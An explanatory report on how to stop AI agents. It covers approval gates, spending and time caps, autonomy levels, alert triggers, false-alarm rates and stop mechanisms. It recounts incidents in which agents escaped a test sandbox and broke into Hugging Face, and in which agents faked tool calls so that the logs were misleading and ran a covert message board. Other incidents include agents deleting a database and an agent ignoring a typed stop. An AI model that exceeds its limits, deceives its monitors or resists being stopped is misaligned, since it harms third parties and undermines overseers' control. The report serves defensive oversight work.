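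Prompts can also fail when the model has the rule but lacks the facts needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examined such cases and found that adding the rules to the prompt reduced violations inconsistently. On long jobs, the harness may also shorten the conversation to save space and lose an instruction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, and adds "do not rely on prompting alone", DIGIT reports. The advice comes from an interim blog post of 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

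### Approval before irreversible acts

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a booking agent that removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The directorate recommends that a person review and approve what agents do. This works only if someone lists the actions that need approval and the reviewer reads each request properly.

Models are erratic when left to decide which calls need approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) compared three models that had only a prompt to tell them when to ask. One treated the words "please execute" as authorisation, and it let through every dangerous case under a rule that counted an unanswered question as a yes. The other two asked too often, on 28.0% and 62.7% of harmless calls. For an agent that makes 200 harmless calls a day, those rates would produce 56 and about 125 requests.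 Fixed software should therefore decide which calls need approval, and an unanswered request should count as a refusal.

People who approve requests all day stop reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem and adds that an agent with its own aims could exploit it to get risky actions approved. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting wrong proposals in the queue, which would at least measure how serious the problem is.

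EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) cites an opinion by an adviser to the EU's highest court that a decision still counts as fully automated if the person involved cannot influence the outcome. Under that reading, a decision would still be fully automated if a clerk could only click "approve".

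Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the name of the storage, or confirming by text message or email. However, an agent could type the name itself, and it could confirm by email if it can read the inbox. A text message to a person's phone is better, provided the agent has no access to the phone.

Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours instead, including those that software requests, so nobody has to judge the command in advance. This would have made the PocketOS deletion a minor problem. The delay only works if someone notices within two days, and it cannot help with acts such as publishing a customer list, which no company can take back.

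### Caps on money, steps and copies

The invoice agent from the earlier sections may pay up to £5,000 at a time and £40,000 a day. A fraudster who knows the first figure can send eight invoices for £4,900 and stay under both limits. Unusually large bills exceed the single-payment cap and go to a person, but the daily cap determines how much the company can lose, up to £200,000 over a five-day week if nobody notices. The bank is the best place to enforce the daily cap because its records include payments from every copy of the agent, and the agent cannot edit them.

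A cap can also apply to what an agent proposes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme for granting authority to agents in which a value limit may apply even to an agent that can only make suggestions. The limit is useful if the person approving the suggestions is in a hurry.

Caps on steps and running costs mostly protect against loops. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Attackers can cause the same shortage by feeding an agent inputs that use up its computing budget. A cap ends the waste, but it also lets an attacker halt the agent by using up its budget.

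A cap on the number of copies is harder to enforce when agents can create other agents. The harness can count the copies it starts, but it will miss any that an agent launches through another service. A new agent should therefore get a share of its parent's allowance rather than a fresh one.

None of these caps would have saved PocketOS's database. The deletion was one command from one agent, and it moved no money.

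### How long an agent may run

A time cap limits how long an AI system can run, much as drivers' hours rules limit time at the wheel. To set one, an operator needs to know how quickly the risk builds up. The nearest published measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time.

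Suppose that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the chance of success on a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/16). Rearranging gives the longest task for any desired success rate p:

t = 16 × ln p / ln 0.5

The time is about 5.2 hours for 80% success and about 14 minutes for 99%. An operator willing to accept one failure in a hundred could therefore allow only a very small fraction of the headline figure.

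METR's time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The second is well below the 5.2 hours predicted by assuming a constant risk of failure, so that assumption overestimates the model's success on tasks of a few hours. Starting from the 80% figure, the same formula gives about 8 minutes for 99% success. Both 99% estimates are uncertain, because METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and both calculations extend a simple curve far beyond the measurements.

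METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans. An agent may do four hours of human work in much less than four hours, so a 14-minute timer could allow a task that would take a human far longer than 14 minutes. A cap on task size would be closer to what METR measures, but harder to enforce.

Stopping and restarting does not lower the risk by itself. Under the same assumption, 69 tasks of 14 minutes each have a 50% chance of all finishing without a failure, the same as one 16-hour task. The short tasks are safer only if someone checks the work between them and corrects mistakes before the next task builds on them. Running copies in parallel also increases the risk. If ten agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will.

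Failing a task is also different from doing harm. An agent that gives up on a hard problem does no harm, while the agents that loosened their own limits in Hossain and Mahmud's tests were succeeding at what the user had asked. A long time horizon may make harm more likely, because a more capable agent can get further with a bad plan. A time cap can limit slow damage, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, because no operator would set a cap that short.

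### Who may use dangerous functions

Developers limit who can use some dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber risk, according to Axios. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI set this limit voluntarily and enforces it on its own servers, so the company can relax it.

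The developer has to check both the user and the request. A filter may misread a request, particularly when someone splits an attack into innocent-looking questions, and an approved tester may lose a password. The limit would also stop working if someone stole the model weights.

A restriction on users can only be as precise as the developer's knowledge of who they are. The US order in June was aimed at foreign nationals but cut everyone off from the two Anthropic models.

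Employers can restrict users too. Bhatt and Sargeant use the term "algorithmic resignation" for building such restrictions into an AI system, so that it withdraws in certain situations and leaves the decision to a person. The trigger may be the system's uncertainty, the user's expertise or a company policy. A law firm might let staff use a chatbot for internal research but not for advice to clients. The restriction can range from a warning on the screen to a complete block on access.

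Their short conceptual article from 2024 is mainly about people who read AI advice and then decide. A warning can slow such a person down, but an agent receives it only as more text in its prompt, so only the stricter forms of resignation apply to agents. Withdrawing when uncertain also requires a system whose confidence matches its accuracy, and the PocketOS agent, by its own account, had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

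### Limits tied to levels of autonomy

Setting every limit separately for each agent is a lot of work, and several schemes bundle them into levels. Feng and colleagues define five, according to what the user does:

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the tasks and can take over the agent's part at any time.
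- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, and the user can pause it and ask for changes but not take over.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs consent.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, with no control except an emergency off-switch.

The level is a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so the same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for companies' internal agents and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

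Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool would void the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help and then add help until it succeeds often enough. This is a reasonable way to measure how much help an agent needs, but it does not show what the agent does when the user says no, which matters more for a stopping standard. No law requires such certificates, and the proposal includes no trial of them.

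The difference between levels can also be small. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that earns money on its own carries similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval to do so.

Level numbers are not comparable across schemes. The invoice agent is level 2 on Tuan and Sanyal's scale but level 4 on Feng and colleagues'. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* it would be A3, the level for acting alone within bounded authority. A regulator that banned agents "above level 3" would therefore have to specify which scale it was using.

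### Time, area and target in weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. Some defensive systems are exempt from the directive's senior review, unless they select people as targets. The directive is binding internal policy, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

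In a non-binding 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that states adopt new binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used, for example only where no civilians are present.

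A commander decides to launch based on what is in the area at that moment, and the longer the weapon operates, the less that decision reflects what is there. The approval goes out of date even if the weapon works perfectly, so this reason for a time limit is different from the one based on METR's numbers. The same is true of an agent that runs for days on permissions someone checked at the start, so a time cap should require a new decision about the job as well as a restart.

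The directive itself would not limit a hacking agent, because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

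## What triggers a stop, and how the trigger is detected

A stop condition should identify events that cast doubt on whatever the agent would do next. Reaching a usage limit does not always cast such doubt, so it does not always call for a stop. An alert also has to lead to action. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the staff on call let the run continue, and two weeks after the alert the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

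### Six kinds of trigger

Stop conditions fall into six classes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Example for the invoice agent | Can software measure it objectively? | Before or after damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the envelope | The agent tries three times to open the payroll | Yes for actions and resources, poorly for the meaning of a request | Usually before |
| Exceeding a cap | The day's payments reach £40,000 | Yes | Before further loss, but after the payments already made |
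| Suspicious conduct | After a refusal, the agent searches old files for another password | Only partly, since someone must decide what counts as suspicious | Before, if the monitor is quick |
| Actual harm | A supplier's money has gone to a stranger | Usually, once someone notices | After |
| Failure of the monitoring | The log of tool calls stops arriving | Yes | Usually before |
| Human command | The finance director orders a stop | The order is clear, though the reasons may not be | Either |

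Caps and monitoring failures are the easiest triggers to define. For monitoring failures, the monitor can send the harness a signal every few seconds, and the harness can refuse all tool calls when the signal is missing. The agent may have done nothing wrong, but the operator can no longer check.

Suspicious conduct is the hardest trigger to define and probably the most useful, because it can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance. The monitor is often another AI model that scores how suspicious the agent's actions are, and the operator sets the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more bad conduct but also raises more false alarms.

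Actual harm is convincing evidence, but it comes late, and the victim may notice before the operator does. A human can order a stop when the other triggers miss a problem, but only if they are awake, understand what is happening and have the authority to act.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full ability, and intended the agents to work offline and separately. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents escaped this isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared server that supplied them with software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial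 model, also took part.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR, the testing organisation. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages on the shared server, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

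The investigators conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they assumed the scorer would reject such flags. OpenAI's scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so those agents could have submitted theirs and passed. The investigators acknowledge a significant weakness in their work, which is that the transcripts were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, did much of the reading.

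The table shows what each side noticed and when.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents on the shared server | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time an internal OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
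| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After an alert on 5 July, staff took the server offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 9 July | Broke into a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out on 13 July |
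| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The attack first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. By 05:04, working credentials for the company's systems were on the message board, where any of the other agents could use them. Over the weekend the agents ran commands on dozens of servers, gained administrator access to several groups of machines and copied four private code repositories.

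The damage to Hugging Face's customers appears to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests.

Much of the attack ended for reasons nobody has explained, perhaps by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that investigators rated as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

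Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the breach to a system that uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI named its own models on 21 July, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

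### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The triggers in the first table help separate these two kinds of failure.

The simplest missed trigger was an agent going outside its permitted limits. OpenAI had not given many of these agents internet access, so a successful connection to an outside website was a clear breach, whatever the agent was trying to do. A rule that halted a run on any such connection would have applied on 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and in the July tests on 8 July, three days before the attack. Someone at OpenAI saw the forbidden connections in May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know that the message board existed or how much the communication mattered.

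The alert of 27 June was for suspicious conduct. The tool had detected a port sweep, which is a search of a network for ways in. Responders connected the sweep to a test of hacking ability, where an agent is expected to do such things. That may be why they did not stop the run, though OpenAI does not give their reasons. In a hacking test, a monitor that looks for hacking is of little use unless it also checks whether the agent is allowed to attack the computers it targets.

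Staff finally acted on 5 July, after the server failed, so the trigger was actual harm. They closed the route that the agents had used to gain administrator control and removed the shared credentials. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. But tests resumed two days later, before the responders understood what the agents had been doing, and the agents soon found other routes. A stop condition therefore needs to be paired with a condition for restarting. Here, that condition might have been that someone could explain the messages and the persistent stranger's account on the server, as well as the outage.

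OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, but they did not run on these tests. Under a "no monitor, no run" rule, the tests could not have started. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) extends this voluntary rule to all work with tools by the more capable Astra models.

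A cap on reasoning budgets could also have helped, since OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the message board. Stopping agents earlier on tasks that no model had solved would probably have kept many of them off the board, but it would have weakened a test meant to find the limit of the models' ability.

On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the tool correctly raised the alarm. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took over a server outside their test environment. If the alert had automatically suspended the run while people investigated, it could have prevented both.

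### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Besides the training pauses it announced in August, OpenAI changed how staff respond to alerts. Its chain-of-thought monitors now feed a notification system that is meant to reach security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

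Under the new procedure, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone finds a good reason to continue, whereas in June a run continued unless someone found a good reason to stop it. Uncertainty should now count in favour of stopping, which is sensible when investigators can't tell quickly whether an agent is doing its task or attacking a third party.

An agent can do a lot in thirty minutes. In the July attack, only 26 minutes passed between the first data leaving Hugging Face and the credentials appearing on the message board. If the notification and the investigation each took the full half hour, an agent could run for an hour after the monitor flagged it. The procedure also relies on people answering their pages. In August, OpenAI was still working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and it described fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as an end goal.

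OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI tested the monitoring on an attack it had already studied, which is easier to detect than a new one. It published no false-alarm rate with the claim, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the company's safeguards.

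A page sent more than a day before the Hugging Face breach might also have been too late for the Modal customer, whose program the agents had entered about 44 hours before the breach. A page helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's tool had raised an alert two weeks before the breach, so the new rule for responders may matter more than the new monitors.

The record that a monitor reads can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. All the cases they found were small tests. Their finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The agents did not seem to try to disguise their chain of thought, so a monitor reading it could still have noticed the plan, but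 this may not be true of other models.

### How many alerts are false

Monitors miss a lot even when the record is accurate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

Even a much better monitor can raise mostly false alarms if dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that agents run a million sessions, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor detects 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

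| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about 1 in 112. Harmless sessions are so much more common than dangerous ones that a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Detecting every dangerous session would only raise the number of true alerts to 100, with the same 9,999 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave about 100 false alerts and make nearly half of all alerts real.

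If a person has to confirm every alert before anything stops, reviewing the 10,089 alerts at 30 minutes each would take about 5,045 hours, or 631 eight-hour shifts. Each dangerous session would keep running until someone reviewed it. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one will also be tempted to dismiss every alert.

Automatic stops avoid the queue, but they interrupt 9,999 harmless sessions to catch 90 dangerous ones, or about 111 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each interruption. If a false stop wastes £2 of work, all of them together waste about £20,000, and the stops save more than they waste if each dangerous session would have caused more than about £222 of damage. A break-in at another company would easily cost more. But 9,999 false stops would be intolerable if each one shut down a model for all its customers.

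An operator can therefore automate the less disruptive measures, such as holding an agent's next tool call, and require a person to confirm the more disruptive ones. A second monitor can check the alerts before a person does. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. People could review that many, but the monitors would miss 19 dangerous sessions instead of 10. Two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

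The share of alerts that are real also depends on the setting. Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006 test runs is lower than the example's, but at AISI's rate of 10 in 122, about 89% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. A company could reasonably stop agents automatically in a high-risk hacking test but ask a person first when the same monitor flags an agent that processes invoices.

### Automatic stops in financial markets

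Stock markets have used automatic stops for decades, because trading software can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, began installing new software in stages on its eight order-routing servers, but missed one server. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders without accounting for those already filled. The firm sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

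The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an order against Knight in October 2013. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the firm had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. One of the accounts that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected it to an automatic control on its trading. Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was live, and made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. If the firm had stopped trading first, it could have looked for the cause without losing more money.

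The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, was already in force. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have checks that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes, before they reach the market. These checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent would be a check that blocks a tool call before it runs, controlled by whoever is responsible for the agent. Such a check could block a payment over a preset limit without anyone having to confirm that the payment is suspicious.

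American exchanges also have binding rules that halt trading across the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

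These triggers are objective, but they do not identify a cause. A 7% fall may result from a software fault, a panic or a reasonable response to bad news. The exchanges can accept that uncertainty because the first two stops are short and trading resumes automatically. The same approach could suit agents, because a brief automatic hold would need much weaker evidence than a shutdown.

A badly chosen threshold can add to the danger. On 1 January 2016, China introduced a similar rule, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. It attributed part of the problem to a "magnet effect", in which investors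 who saw the index approaching the threshold hurried to sell before trading halted. The two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two in the United States, so a small further fall after trading resumed was enough to close the market. It is unclear from two days of trading how much of the fall the rule caused, since investors had other reasons to sell.

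There was a faint parallel on the Hugging Face attackers' message board. Some agents looked for others that had little budget left, and so less to lose, and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. This is weak evidence that a stop condition would have the same effect, because the agents were running out of budget and some had already seen a flag that they expected to disqualify them. But it is a reason to test how agents behave just below a threshold, and to be cautious about telling them where it is.

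## How a stop is carried out

After a trigger fires, someone has to cut something off, and their choice determines how quickly the harm ends and what else stops with it. Feldgoise and colleagues describe "intervention levels" that range from the software an agent uses down to the hardware it runs on. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a stop there. The table applies this idea to eight levels. Its speeds are rough estimates, except for the 35 seconds, which is OpenAI's own figure for its Control Room system.

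| Level | Who holds the control | How fast it works | What else it switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | Whoever runs the harness, or the service that receives the tool call | At once, if a check runs before the call | Nothing |
| Agent process | Whoever runs the machine the agent is on | Seconds | The agent's other work |
| Credentials | The service that issued them | At once for new logins, up to hours for tokens already issued | Other software that uses the same credentials |
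| User account | The employer or the service provider | Seconds to minutes | The person's other agents, and often their own work |
| Model service | The company that runs the model | 35 seconds for one OpenAI research job | Nothing else if it blocks one job, every customer if it withdraws the model |
| Network | The operator, an internet provider or the site under attack | Seconds for one rule, longer if several companies must act | Other traffic on the same connection |
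| Chips | The cloud company or data centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Other jobs on the same chips |
| Data centre | The operator or the electricity supplier | Minutes | Everything else in the building |

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level has narrow and broad measures. A network operator can block a single address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. A measure in a lower row is therefore not always more disruptive than one in a higher row.

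A stop at one level can also fail because of what happens at another. Server software often restarts programs that end unexpectedly, and may move a job to another machine if a chip goes offline, so the operator has to switch off this automatic recovery as well. Cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing new steps, but the agent may already have written and started a program that can run without the model.

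OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, explains that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A token may remain valid after a task ends if the agent has already passed it to another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. The guide advises companies to be able to do both, and to start by revoking the narrowest authority that will contain the problem.

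Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice in its non-binding interim post of August 2026. It says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than stopping the agent's process, and that the centre also recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the link to the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the centre advises separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. An agent that takes over its own machine would then not automatically control the link to the model.

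The centre's strictest network setting allows no outside connections and uses a model hosted on site. This makes it harder for an agent to reach other people's systems, but no outside provider can then refuse the agent's requests, so the organisation has to be able to refuse them itself.

To block an agent that is attacking it, a website must be able to recognise the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, only seven of which publish stable identifying details and IP address ranges. Six present themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so a site that tried to block them could easily block human visitors too.

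### Typing "stop"

Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was using OpenClaw, a program that runs agents on a person's own computer, when her agent began deleting her email. She typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting. By the time she reached her desktop computer and ended the process by hand, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive. The agent also ignored a confirmation step she had set up.

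This second-hand account does not give a technical cause. In general, a typed stop can fail in two ways. The harness may hold a new message until the model has finished its current series of tool calls. Once the message arrives, it is more text in the prompt, and the model may give it less weight than the original task. Either way, the stop depends on the model responding correctly. Ending the process avoids this dependence because the operating system closes the program.

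A harness can avoid the problem by intercepting a stop button or a fixed stop word before it reaches the model, then refusing every further tool call. The command should also work from wherever the user is. Yue had to get to her desktop to stop the agent, which kept deleting in the meantime.

Twenty of the 30 agents in the index had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that can act autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents or withdraw the whole deployment, so a company with one faulty agent must either leave it running or interrupt the others. Twelve of the 30 either didn't let users monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a usage limit, so users might not know that an agent was doing something they needed to stop.

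Staufer and colleagues used public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so a documented stop may not work, and a product may have a stop that its documentation doesn't mention. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments for only four agents. An undocumented stop is still of little use in an emergency if the customer doesn't know where to find it.

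### What continues after the agent stops

Suppose the company with the invoice agent also has a purchasing agent, and staff stop it just after it has sent a £3,000 deposit through the bank, queued an email accepting a supplier's offer, and asked a freight firm's agent to book a lorry. Ending the purchasing agent's process affects none of these actions. Staff have to cancel any that have not yet happened, reverse any that have, and reconcile the company's log with the other parties' records.

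A Gulf News opinion piece describes a similar hypothetical case in which a business has to check whether a payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. If the bank holds payments until the evening, staff can cancel the deposit. Once the supplier has the money, the business will usually need the supplier's agreement to get it back.

The timing of a stop can also create a false record. If the process ends after sending the payment instruction but before receiving the bank's reply, the company's log shows the payment as unfinished while the bank's log shows it as completed. A restarted agent could then pay the deposit again. If each payment has a unique reference, the bank can reject the duplicate and staff can match the two records more easily.

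The email is on a mail server, which will send it without the agent. An administrator can delete it while still in the queue. After delivery, staff can write to the supplier to withdraw the acceptance, but by then the company may have a contract, or the supplier may have started making the goods. To reconcile this action, staff need to find out who received the email and what they did in response.

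When a company's purchasing agent delegates a task to a freight firm's agent, the company cannot end the freight agent's process because it runs on the freight firm's computers. Revoking the purchasing agent's login blocks new requests, but the freight agent may hold a token that remains valid. OpenAI's guide says that suspending an agent should stop new tokens from being issued, end the related tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to other services. The freight firm must also be willing to act on the revocation. If its agent has already booked the lorry, cancelling may incur a fee. Reconciling requires a list of everything the freight agent did for the task, including anything it delegated to others. This list is hard to compile unless every request carried the same task number.

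Meanwhile, the purchasing agent's own dashboard would show no activity. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

OpenAI's guide measures this risk by the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. The invoice agent can spend £40,000 before it reaches the daily cap if the bank sends its payments immediately, but it can't complete any of them alone if a member of staff has to release them each evening. A company can therefore reduce the damage that a stop wouldn't undo, but it has to do so before the agent starts.

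### Safe states and machine stops

A stop should leave the system in a safe state, and cutting everything off at once may not do that. An agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records to a new database could leave customer records split between the old database and the new one. A car that stops in a motorway lane is still in danger.

Machinery engineers have long dealt with this problem. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The third column of the table is an analogy and does not come from the standard.

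| Category | What the machine does | Equivalent for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts cuts out at once | End the process and revoke the login | A heavy blade may keep spinning, and a payment may be half recorded |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power cuts out | Take no new invoices, finish or undo the current payment, then revoke the login | It takes longer, and the controls must still work |
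| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | Refuse every tool call, but keep the process, its memory and its login | The machine can start again if the hold fails |

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risks of the machine. Category 2 is for ordinary stops. Resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, so someone has to give a separate command to restart it. The standard is voluntary, but EU law requires most machines to have an emergency stop, and manufacturers use the standard to show that theirs complies.

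Category 2 would suit cases where the agent has done nothing suspicious, such as when the order ledger goes offline. The agent can resume quickly and its memory remains available. Category 2 is a poor choice for an agent that has been searching for other people's passwords, because the agent's login still works if the hold fails.

For a Category 1 stop, the operator has to decide who or what finishes the current job. If the agent is being stopped because it may be acting harmfully, the operator should not rely on it to complete or undo its own payment. Fixed software can do this instead, for example by treating the payment and its ledger entry as one transaction that either goes through completely or not at all. Otherwise, a staff member has to do it.

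### Choosing how hard to stop

Machine operators usually have one emergency button, but an AI operator can use a graduated response, a series of measures of rising severity. For the invoice agent, these could be:

1. Slow the agent down to one payment an hour.
2. Hold its payments, but let it read and sort invoices.
3. Suspend it, keeping its memory and login.
4. End its process and revoke its login.
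5. Ask the model's provider to block every request from the company's account.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

How severe the first measure should be depends on how fast the feared harm would happen and whether anyone could undo it, so it need not be the mildest one available. Throttling works against damage that accumulates, such as a long run of small incorrect payments, but not against a single destructive command like the one at PocketOS.

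Each measure also needs a time limit, after which the response becomes stricter unless someone confirms that the danger has passed. Without one, an operator could leave a misbehaving agent throttled for days. To confirm that a measure has worked, the operator should check records that the agent cannot edit. For the invoice agent, that would be the bank's list of attempted payments.

OpenAI's guide recommends limiting automatic responses to narrow containment measures that the company has approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to people. This limits the harm from false alarms, but it is riskier at night, when nobody may be available to order stronger measures. Turner reports that the National Cyber Security Centre suggests running early experiments during office hours and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

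### Testing a stop that is rarely used

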